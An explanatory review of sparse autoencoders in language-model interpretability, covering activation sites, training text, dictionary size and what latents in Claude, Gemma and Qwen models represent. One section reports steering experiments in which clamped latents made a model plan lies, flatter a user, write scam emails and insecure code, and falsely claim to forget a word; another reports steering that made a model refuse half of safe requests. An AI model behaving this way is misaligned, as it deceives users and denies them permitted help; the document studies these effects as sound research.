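If the circle is used on 10% of tokens, the ten extra latents reduce the average error per token by 0.0024, or 0.00024 each. A latent for a separate feature of length 1 that occurs on one token in 10,000 would reduce the average error by only 0.0001. Training on squared error therefore favours dividing the circle more finely over learning the rare feature. The error can keep falling as the dictionary grows, even if few of the added latents represent anything new.

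He et al. found that, on the attention outputs of Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries of about 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently across layers than dictionaries of about 16,000 at the same L0. They suggest that the extra latents split stable features into less consistent pieces, but they did not test this explanation.

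## Choosing the site, the data and the model to train on

Before training a dictionary, researchers choose an activation site, a body of text and a version of the language model. These choices limit what the dictionary can contain, whatever its size or architecture. A dictionary trained on one attention layer cannot capture what only a later MLP layer computes, and a dictionary is unlikely to learn a latent for a concept that rarely appears in its training data.

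### Residual stream, MLP and attention

Training takes the least compute at sites with the fewest dimensions. An MLP layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream, so a dictionary trained on its neurons needs about four times as many parameters per latent. The layer's output has the same number of dimensions as the stream, so training on the output avoids these extra parameters.

Training sparse autoencoders at every site can require a lot of storage. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes sparse autoencoders for the residual stream, MLP output and attention output of every layer in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Storing 8 billion activations takes about 110 terabytes for one site in one layer of the 9B model, and about 19 petabytes for every site and layer of both models. The team stored activations rather than generating them during training because it estimated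 that keeping them on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than recomputing them once.

The sites also hold different information, since an attention or MLP output comes from a single layer. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream for Claude 3 Sonnet partly because they suspected that models spread some features over several layers, which they call cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on one layer's output would capture only part of such a feature. The stream contains the sum of the parts from all earlier layers, but not the parts that later layers add.

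In Gemma 2, replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the model's loss more than replacing an MLP or attention output did, even though the fraction of variance left unexplained was roughly similar at all three sites. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because a single layer's output is usually a small part of the stream. Suppose the stream has a variance of 100 and one layer's output has a variance of 4. If a dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained at each site, replacing the stream introduces an error with a variance of 20, while replacing the layer's output introduces an error with a variance of 0.8.

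Loss recovered can hide this difference because its baseline changes with the site. Suppose that zeroing one layer's output raises the loss by 0.05 and replacing it with its reconstruction raises the loss by 0.01, while the same increases for the residual stream are 8 and 0.2. The loss recovered is 80% for the layer and 97.5% for the stream, although the stream's reconstruction raises the loss 20 times as much.

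The ranking of sites varies between models. On Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues found that dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs tended to preserve the model's predictions better than those for attention outputs. They took the attention output after the layer's final linear map, while the Gemma dictionaries were trained on it before that map. Neither team tested whether this difference affects the ranking.

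A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. Its latents therefore approximate the layer's computation instead of describing the activation at one site.

### What attention outputs contain

An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) concatenated the outputs of all heads in a layer and trained one dictionary on the resulting vector. Each decoder column therefore has a slice for every head. The length of a slice, divided by the sum of all the slices' lengths, roughly measures how much that head contributes to the latent. If a column has slices of length 3, 1 and 1, the first head's share is 60%.

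The team trained a dictionary for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small and judged 30 latents per layer by hand. The table shows four of these layers and one layer of Gemma-2B:

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
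| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

In GPT-2 small, an average of 80% of latents were interpretable. With 30 latents per layer, the margin of error around 80% is about 14 percentage points, so small differences between layers mean little.

Many of the latents depend on earlier text, which fits attention's role of moving information. Some track a broad topic, such as pets, and others a local property, such as whether the current sentence is a question. A third group performs induction, continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. One such latent fires on "black" after an earlier "blackboard" and promotes "board" as the next token.

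Kissane and colleagues tested this "board" latent on a million tokens and found 68 cases where a simple rule for the pattern applied but the latent did not activate. In all 68, a human reader could see that "board" was not the right prediction, often because the context gave stronger reasons to repeat another word. The team knew of no induction latents from MLP dictionaries and suggested that they occur only in attention. If so, a researcher who studied only MLP layers would miss hundreds of induction latents.

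### Early, middle and late layers

Researchers often choose the middle of the model because they expect the activations there to be the most abstract, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet. Kissane and colleagues found some support for this expectation when they examined the ten latents most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. In layers 0 to 3, the latents were mostly for single tokens, pairs of tokens and other syntactic patterns. Those in layers 4 to 9 covered more complex grammatical and semantic groups, and those in the last layers were less abstract again.

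Early layers can be harder to reconstruct than later, more abstract ones. In Qwen3-1.7B, dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs preserved the model's predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in layers 2 to 4, and gradually better from layer 5 to layer 27. He et al. suggest, but did not directly test, that layers 2 to 4 mix features more strongly as the model moves from local patterns to meaning.

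Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided choosing a layer by training one dictionary on the residual stream at every layer. They found that a latent was often active at only one layer for a given token, and that layer could differ between tokens. They had expected a latent that became active at one layer to stay active at later ones, since the stream carries information forward. Their finding means that a dictionary for a single layer can miss a latent that is active a few layers earlier or later.

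### Reading a whole turn at once

All the dictionaries described so far encode one token at a time, which produces an unwieldy amount of data for long conversations. With an L0 of 128, a 500-token reply has 64,000 latent activations, many of which concern syntax or particular words rather than the reply as a whole.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, instead average the residual stream over all tokens in one turn of a conversation (one message from the user or the assistant). They train an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder on these averages, so each turn has about 128 active latents regardless of its length. Averaging favours properties that persist across the turn. In a turn of 100 tokens, a direction with value 2 on every token still has value 2 in the average, while a direction with value 10 on a single token falls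 to 0.1.

The team trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using real chatbot conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The text contained 266 million tokens but only about 1.58 million turns. Training took about an hour and a half on four graphics cards. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary per-token dictionary and two designs that combine both levels.

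The first combined design is nested, like a Matryoshka autoencoder. All its latents together reconstruct single tokens, while the first half must also reconstruct the turn's average. The second design has one dictionary for the average and a separate one for each token's difference from it. The table gives each design's squared error, divided by the mean squared length of the activations:

| Dictionary | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
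|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate dictionaries | 0.128 | 0.212 |

Always predicting zero scores 1 on this scale. The turn-averaged dictionary scores worse than that on single tokens, so it cannot replace a per-token dictionary. The nested design comes close to the best score on both.

In one example, a chatbot was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95. The most active per-token latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while one of the most active turn-averaged latents was described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". Der and colleagues picked this and similar examples by hand to illustrate the contrast between per-token and turn-averaged latents.

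Anthropic also ran a broader comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. It reports that the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time when asked which set described a turn more completely. But the judge picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% of the time with per-token latents, which often name specific words. The gain in quality extended to turns of roughly 25,000 tokens, 150 times the training average. Anthropic presents all these results as preliminary.

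The preference for turn-averaged latents may partly reflect how the latents were described. Claude described turn-averaged latents from whole turns and per-token latents from individual highlighted tokens, so the turn-averaged descriptions were likely to be broader. However, the nested dictionary had a latent for incorrect answers to puzzles, even though its descriptions also came from highlighted tokens. Averaging also weights every token equally, although models sometimes concentrate information at particular tokens, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

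A related method keeps single tokens as input. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary dictionaries often recover only noisy or very local concepts, and they train some latents to have similar values on neighbouring tokens. Der and colleagues object that latents for abstract concepts often fire at scattered positions, which this training would discourage.

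### What the training text leaves out

Most dictionaries learn from text similar to the language model's own training data, which is mainly web pages. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether such a dictionary is adequate for studying a chatbot. They trained two ReLU dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the residual stream of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large general text collection, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M. They applied the model's chat formatting to both datasets and kept everything else the same.

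| Training text | Test text | L0 | Unexplained variance | Rise in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 18.8% | 0.390 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 24.6% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 25.9% | 0.616 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 19.2% | 0.280 |

Each dictionary did better on its own kind of text, but neither failed on the other. The difference was much larger for one specific behaviour, refusing harmful requests. Earlier research had found that a single direction largely controls refusal in chat models. This direction is the average activation at the end of harmful requests minus the average at the end of harmless ones.

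The chat dictionary had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile dictionary had no equivalent, and its closest latent fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred. It took more than 32 Pile latents to match the refusal direction better than one chat latent did. Removing the chat latent's direction from the model suppressed refusals more than removing the closest Pile latent's direction, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

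The team trained only one dictionary per dataset, on a very small model, so chance may account for part of the gap. He and colleagues, by contrast, used latents from dictionaries trained on educational web pages to make Qwen3 chat models refuse. Their test was easier, because they counted any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. A latent that merely promotes apologies could pass without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

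Other comparisons favour matching the training text to the purpose. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* cites a report by McGrath that chat data gave the most useful latents for chat applications of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It also reports that when Bricken and colleagues added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, the dictionary learned more latents on the subject and classifiers built on them improved. In Gemma Scope, the dictionaries harmed the model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, probably because the training text was mostly English.

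Passage length also matters. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error in the residual stream and attention outputs was close to zero on the first few tokens and rose with position. The error was nearly flat after about 100 tokens in attention outputs but levelled off more gradually in the residual stream. Training on 64-token passages, as Gao and colleagues did, therefore leaves out many of the activations that are harder to reconstruct.

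Another way to reach rare concepts is to change the loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite tilted risk as a method for giving high-loss examples more weight. One form of it replaces the average loss with the logarithm of the average of eᴸ, where L is the loss on one token. If 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one rare token has a loss of 5, the rare token receives about 36% of the weight in the gradient instead of 1%. Noisy tokens, which no dictionary can reconstruct well, may gain weight for the same reason.

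Training text can probably also be too narrow. In the discussion under *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, one commenter guesses that a dictionary trained on very few concepts would use its spare latents for niche combinations of them, which would make splitting worse.

### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of getting a latent. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet short phrases such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description specifically covered the concept.

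Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in its largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. The team looked only at the five strongest latents for each borough, so it may have missed some, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The team then examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Common concepts almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In a dictionary with N latents that fire, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent if it occurred slightly less than once in N tokens. That frequency is about one in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and one in 12 million for the largest, which had 34 million latents, most of them dead. The pattern was similar in all four categories.

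If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents. At 1,000 training examples per latent, that dictionary would need a trillion tokens.

The rule also gives a rough explanation for the refusal result. A dictionary of 32,768 latents should cover concepts that occur at least once in about 33,000 tokens. Messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M average about 170 tokens, so a request and its reply take about 340. A latent that fires on one token at the end of each harmful request would fire that often if about 1% of requests were harmful. Such requests are probably much rarer in general text.

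This evidence is limited because Templeton and colleagues estimated a concept's frequency by searching for its name with a space on either side, which miscounts ambiguous words such as "lead". The dictionary's training text also closely resembled the text used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so a rare concept may lack a latent either because it appeared too rarely in the dictionary's training text or because the model itself represents it poorly.

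A reconstruction can include a concept that has no dedicated latent. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City. A latent can also fire on kinds of input that were missing from the dictionary's training data. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained only on text, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired on pictures of it.

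### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Companies first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and hold conversations. A dictionary trained on the base model would be much more useful if it also worked on the fine-tuned version.

Lieberum and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on a base model also work on its instruction-tuned version, using 1,024 replies from the tuned Gemma 2 9B. Dictionaries trained on the base model raised the tuned model's loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the tuned model. The gap was larger for unexplained variance. The team suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds some new ones for chat. If the new features have little effect on the next token, missing them would increase unexplained variance more than loss.

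The comparison favored the base dictionaries. The tuned model's dictionaries were trained on the same general documents as the base dictionaries, wrapped in chat-message markers. Dictionaries trained on real conversations might have shown a larger gap.

Transfer can also fail. An earlier study by Kissane, Krzyzanowski, Conmy and Nanda found that dictionaries transferred well between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, but not between those of the first Gemma 2B. Even where transfer worked, the dictionaries were bad at reconstructing the less than 1% of activations with unusually large norms, such as those at the start of a text.

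Brief further training can make up for much of what a base dictionary lacks. In the same study, the team continued training the Mistral-7B base dictionary on 5 million chat activations, and it became about as sparse and accurate as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million.

The refusal experiments suggest that the choice of text can matter more than the choice of model. The team also trained dictionaries on the base version of Qwen1.5 0.5B and used them to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed it more faithfully than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The first dictionary also had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the second, although the base model had never learned to refuse requests as a chatbot does.

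## Large dictionaries on language models and what they contain

Anthropic and OpenAI have trained dictionaries with millions of latents on a single layer of a commercial model. Google DeepMind, Alibaba and others have trained smaller dictionaries on every layer of open models, and have usually published the dictionaries' weights.

### The main dictionaries

Alibaba has two collections for its Qwen models. Its Qwen team describes the first in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), and Alibaba Cloud gives the amount of training text. He and colleagues, also at Alibaba, trained the second on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The table's entries for Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, and Llama Scope rely on a comparison by He and colleagues.

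| Dictionaries | Model | Site | Latents per dictionary | Variant | Training text | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, middle layer | 1.0, 4.2 and 33.6 million | ReLU with L1 | Amount unpublished | Examples online |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | TopK | 40 billion tokens | Code and online viewer |
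| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 family | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs, transcoders | 16,000 to at least 256,000 | JumpReLU | Proprietary | Open weights |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 family | Same as Gemma Scope | 16,000 to at least 256,000 | JumpReLU | Proprietary | Open weights |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | Same as Gemma Scope | 32,000 and 128,000 | TopK | SlimPajama, a public dataset | Open weights |
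| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream, every layer | 32,768 to 131,072 | TopK | 0.5 billion tokens | Open weights |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat versions | Residual stream, MLP and attention outputs (8B: residual stream, first nine layers) | 16,000 and 65,000 | JumpReLU | 5 to 9 billion tokens | Weights promised |

The comparison omits the widest Qwen-Scope dictionaries, so its figures for the other collections may also be incomplete.

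Qwen-Scope has 544 dictionaries, two for each layer of seven models. Together they have about 37 million latents, only slightly more than Anthropic's largest dictionary has for one layer. The open collections are better suited to comparing layers, but the commercial ones are more likely to contain rare concepts, because rarer concepts need larger dictionaries.

Even the dictionaries trained on commercial models describe a layer only partially. For Claude 3 Sonnet, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance.

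Most of what researchers know about the contents of very large dictionaries comes from the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. Templeton and colleagues could not inspect millions of latents, so they usually wrote a prompt about a concept and looked at which latents were most active. The most active latents often responded to punctuation or particular words. To filter these out, they used several prompts on the same subject and discarded latents that also fired on contrasting prompts. Their catalogue reflects what they searched for, so it is poor evidence of how common each kind of latent is.

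For many latents, they also tested how clamping affected the model's output. Clamping means fixing a latent at a chosen value while the model runs. They expressed this value as a multiple of the latent's highest value on the dictionary's training text.

### People and places

The dictionary of 4 million latents has separate latents for Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. They fire on the person's name, descriptions of the person and related history. For example, passages that strongly activate the Franklin latent discuss her X-ray images and whether Watson and Crick stole her research. The largest dictionary has latents for Rwanda, Canada, Belgium and Iceland, and many country latents also fire on descriptions of the country.

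Several latents usually represent different aspects of the same word. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents in the largest dictionary responded to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- the word "bridge" in several languages
- words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

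A single activation can therefore contain a specific object, its category and the wording of the phrase at the same time.

Some of these latents take part in the model's reasoning. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which the model correctly completes with "Sacramento". They then set each active latent to zero, one at a time, and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which one would expect the model to need. The prompt doesn't mention California or the Lakers.

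A list of the most active latents would not have revealed this. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

As a check, the researchers asked instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as expected if the model uses each one only where it is relevant. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the most influential latents mostly concerned the wording of the input or the next token, perhaps because the relevant reasoning happened in other layers.

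### Code and lists

Many latents respond to basic elements of code, and Python text colored by which of them fire looks like the syntax highlighting in a code editor. Some also fire on related languages such as Java, but not on more distant ones such as Haskell. Other latents fire at a particular position in a list, whatever the item there. They don't fire on the first line of a series of lists, probably because nothing yet shows that the text is a list.

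One latent responds to several kinds of code errors. Templeton and colleagues found it with a short Python function in which the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it does not simply detect typing errors. It also responded to division by zero, array overflows and attempts to add a string to a number. The researchers suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error.

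Clamping this latent to three times its maximum activation made the model respond to correct code with an invented error message. Clamping it to minus five times its maximum made the model respond to faulty code with the result that the corrected code would have produced. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, though this depended on the exact wording of the prompt.

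Another latent represents functions that perform addition. It fires on the name "bar" if the code defines "bar" as a function that adds two numbers, but not if "bar" multiplies them. It also fires if "bar" calls another function that adds. The name is the same in every case, so the latent must depend on what the function does.

The team then asked the model for the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Normally the model correctly answered 2. When the team set the addition latent to five times its maximum, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

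### Concepts shared across languages and images

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the Golden Gate Bridge latent depended on English by measuring activations on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets. In every language tested, this latent had the highest average activation of any in the dictionary.

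Some latents connect text and images at a more abstract level. One fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, advertisements for devices that record keystrokes, and jewelry with a concealed USB drive. A latent for insecure code also fires on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The dictionary was trained only on text, so it could not have learned these responses from images.

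However, the team chose the test images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. It also found latents that fired strongly on many images regardless of their content, and had to filter these out. The examples show that some latents work across text and images, but not how many do.

Qwen-Scope contains a more systematic test, using toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages. For each language and layer, the Qwen team scored every latent by the share of toxic texts on which it fired minus the share of harmless ones. For example, a latent that fired on 60% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones would score 0.58. The team then labelled a text as toxic if any of the highest-scoring latents fired anywhere in it.

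With at most ten latents, this rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 on new English texts, at the best layer of both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Using more than a few latents helped little. One likely reason is that false alarms add up. If ten latents each fired independently on 2% of harmless texts, the rule would wrongly flag 18% of them.

The toxicity latents were only partly shared between languages. The ten best latents for each language overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. Latents selected on English text worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and especially poorly for Amharic. Transfer was better in the larger model. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is therefore not reliable evidence of how Qwen models represent broader concepts. The two results also measure different things, since toxicity covers many kinds of text and its expression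 may vary more between languages than references to one bridge do.

### Latents related to harmful behavior

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents related to the ways in which a language model might cause harm. The table gives six that they clamped and the resulting changes:

| Latent | Multiple of maximum | Effect on Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 5 | Wrote a C program with a memory error |
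| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Praised a user extravagantly for "inventing" an old saying |
| Awareness of gender bias | 5 | Used only female pronouns for a nurse and discussed the stereotype |
| Secrecy | 5 | Planned to lie to the user and keep a secret |
| Scam emails | 10 | Wrote a request for $1,000,000 that it would normally refuse to write |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternated between racist abuse and condemnation of itself |

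The memory error was realistic. The program reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, so copying the text would overwrite neighboring memory. It also didn't release the memory afterward. Without clamping, the model wrote the program correctly.

The sycophancy test used the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Normally, the model told the user that the phrase was already well known. With the latent clamped, it called the user an "unmatched genius".

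Several other latents concern the pursuit of power. One fires on text about biding one's time or hiding one's strength. Others fire on expressions of a desire to seize power, plots to take over the world, and AI that improves itself. The texts are often less dramatic than these descriptions. For example, the latent the team labelled "treacherous turns" fires on accounts of people who reveal their true aims after some event, including complaints about online platforms that introduced advertising once they became dominant.

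The team also found latents that made Claude 3 Sonnet more honest when clamped. When told to forget a word, the model falsely claimed that it had. A latent for inner conflict and dilemmas was active just before this answer. Clamping it to twice its maximum made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget information. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. The researchers say they might not have predicted that an inner-conflict latent would matter here.

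### Why a latent for lying does not show that a model lies

Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring much from the existence of these latents. A model can have a concept of lying, or even the ability to lie, without lying to its users. It needs some representation of betrayal, flattery and murderous robots to predict its training text, which includes many stories about them. The team therefore considers it more informative to study when the latents fire, such as whether they fire when users try to bypass the model's safeguards or ask about its goals.

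The clamping results do not remove this problem. They show that a direction can cause a behavior, but the team usually had to use values outside the latent's normal range to get interesting results. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. A clamped latent also stays on at every token, even where it would normally be off. The racist output, for example, does not show that Claude 3 Sonnet would produce such text in ordinary use.

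The team also did not show that any of these latents are useful for making models safer, and described them only as plausibly useful. For instance, a clamping experiment does not test whether a latent can detect deception, which would require it to fire when the model itself is deceptive and stay off when the model merely discusses deception.

### The assistant's representation of itself

Chat models take on the persona of a helpful AI assistant. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fires on dialogue and mentions of assistants, and is active across a wide range of chat prompts. When they clamped it to minus two times its maximum and asked the model who it was, the model replied that it was a person there to help. Without clamping, it described itself as an AI created by Anthropic. The latent seems to contribute to the assistant persona, though the dictionary's training text included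 no conversations in Claude's chat format.

The team then looked for latents that were active when users asked questions such as "What is it like to be you?" but not when they asked about the weather. Among the strongest were latents for:

- ghosts, souls and angels
- AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity
- confinement or entrapment
- insincere replies such as "I'm fine"
- fictional characters who realize that they are fictional

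These results suggest that the model's representation of its persona draws on familiar stories about AI. They are not evidence that the model is conscious or has harmful goals. A latent for emotions may be active because the model is about to generate a denial that it has any, and a latent for dangerous AI may help produce a statement that developers trained the model to be harmless.

### Refusing requests

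In Claude 3 Sonnet, a general latent for harm contributes to refusals. It fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this latent promoted the word "cannot" at the start of the answer more strongly than any other, according to a linear estimate of each latent's effect.

He and colleagues used latents to make two Qwen3 models refuse more often. They recorded which latents were active during a single refusal of a request to hack into a computer, selected the most effective one, and added its direction to the residual stream. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, this had the following effect on Qwen3-4B:

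| Change to the model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 3.2% |
| Refusal latent | 95.0% | 51.6% |
| Random latent | 2.3% | 3.1% |

The refusal latent made the model reject half of the safe requests, so it promotes refusal in general more than it helps the model recognize harm. The random latent's result is harder to interpret because the team identified refusals by set phrases, so incoherent answers would count as compliance. Even with the refusal latent, the refusal rate for unsafe requests fell almost to zero when the change was too strong.

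### How a developer uses its dictionaries

The Qwen team presents its dictionaries as tools for developing and assessing models. In one case, a Qwen3 model received an English prompt but mixed Chinese into its answer. The team ranked the latents by their activation on the answer and found that one for the Chinese language was strongly active. Suppressing it removed the Chinese and preserved the intended English response. In another case, activating a latent for classical Chinese changed the style of a modern story.

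Suppressing a latent in this way leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the team also used latents during training. It added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalizes the activation of language-specific latents, in order to reduce unwanted language mixing. To discourage endless repetition, it amplified latents associated with repetition and used the resulting repetitive answers as negative examples in reinforcement learning. Such answers are otherwise rare, so the model would have few chances to learn to avoid them.

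Researchers can also use latents to compare benchmarks, which are sets of test questions for evaluating models. For each benchmark, the team collected every latent that was active on the last token of at least one question. About 63% of the latents for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were also active on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 10% of the latents for MATH were active on GSM8K.

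The team suggests that a developer who already uses MATH could drop GSM8K with little loss. But part of the asymmetry between the two benchmarks may come from their number of questions, since each extra question can only add latents to a benchmark's set. Also, 37% of the latents for GSM8K do not appear in the set for MATH.

Comparing the overlap with actual test results provides better evidence. If two benchmarks measure similar abilities, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the overlap in latents correlated at 0.68 with the similarity in models' scores. Stronger models do better on almost everything, which can make unrelated benchmarks look similar. After the team controlled for this using scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the correlation rose to 0.76. Overlap may therefore help developers decide which benchmarks to examine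 more closely, but it is not accurate enough to replace running the models.

Other researchers can inspect some of the same latents. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing dictionaries, hosts Qwen-Scope latents for Qwen3.5-9B.

### Latents that resist interpretation

Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents from Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons and found that the latents were easier to interpret on average. They do not report what share of the latents they could not interpret. That share would depend on whether it includes dead latents, which have no examples to interpret.

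Kissane and colleagues judged attention latents from smaller dictionaries by hand and found that about a fifth in GPT-2 small and a third in one layer of Gemma-2B were not interpretable. These figures are a rough guide and may not apply to residual-stream dictionaries with millions of latents. They also depend on how strictly a rater judges explanations.

Automatic methods also leave open whether a latent has a coherent meaning. Gao and colleagues use an automatic procedure to describe latents by short token patterns, and they give two examples. For one latent, 97% of the tokens that matched its patterns activated it, and the patterns covered 56% of its activations. For the other, the figures were 6% and 5%. The second latent may have no coherent meaning, or it may respond to something that short token patterns cannot express.

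## Testing what a single latent represents

A label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" can stand for four different claims about a latent:

1. Specificity: when the latent fires, the text concerns the bridge.
2. Sensitivity: when the text concerns the bridge, the latent fires.
3. Effect: changing the latent's value changes the output as the label predicts.
4. Use: the model relies on the latent when it runs normally.

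Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tokens refer to the bridge. A latent that fires on eight of them and nowhere else has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 80%. A latent that fires on all ten and on 40 other tokens has a specificity of 20% and a sensitivity of 100%. (Statisticians call this kind of specificity "precision". In medicine, "specificity" means the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves out, which would be 96% for the second latent.)

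A latent can also track the bridge perfectly along a direction that later layers do not use, so changing its value has no effect. A large push along some other direction may make the model write about the bridge even though the model never uses that direction on its own. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same distinction for sentiment. A latent might predict a text's sentiment, help a researcher change the sentiment of the output, or be part of how the model itself determines sentiment, and each of these claims needs a separate test.

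### Writing and scoring a description

Most descriptions of a latent start from the passages where it fires most strongly, and this makes latents look more specific than they are. Sampling passages from the whole range of activation values is a harder test, as seen with the Arabic script latent.

A language model can also write descriptions of a latent and score them. In earlier tests, the model predicted the latent's value on each token. In detection scoring, a language model judge only has to identify which of several unseen passages activate the latent. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method, and its score is the share of passages that the judge classifies correctly.

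The score depends heavily on which non-activating passages the test includes. Suppose a test for the Golden Gate Bridge latent has ten passages about the bridge and ten random ones. Predictions based on the description "famous bridges" would be right for all 20, although the description is too broad. If five of the random passages are replaced with passages about the Brooklyn Bridge, only 15 predictions would be right. Such near misses are called hard negatives. The tester must also decide how strong an activation counts as firing, because a latent may respond weakly to near misses.

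A description can pass this test and still fit other latents equally well. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a description distinguishes its latent from similar ones, and they cite methods that revise descriptions after finding counterexamples.

All these descriptions are based on the inputs that activate a latent. A latent can also be described by the tokens it promotes, which can differ from the tokens it fires on. For example, the induction latent that promotes "board" fires on "black".

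### Strong and weak firings of the Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton and colleagues tested the specificity of this latent by asking Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the latent's description fit the text in about 1,000 cases where it fired. A score of 0 meant the description was irrelevant to the whole passage, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified the activating text. Almost all strong activations were on text about the bridge. Weaker activations also occurred on text about similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks.

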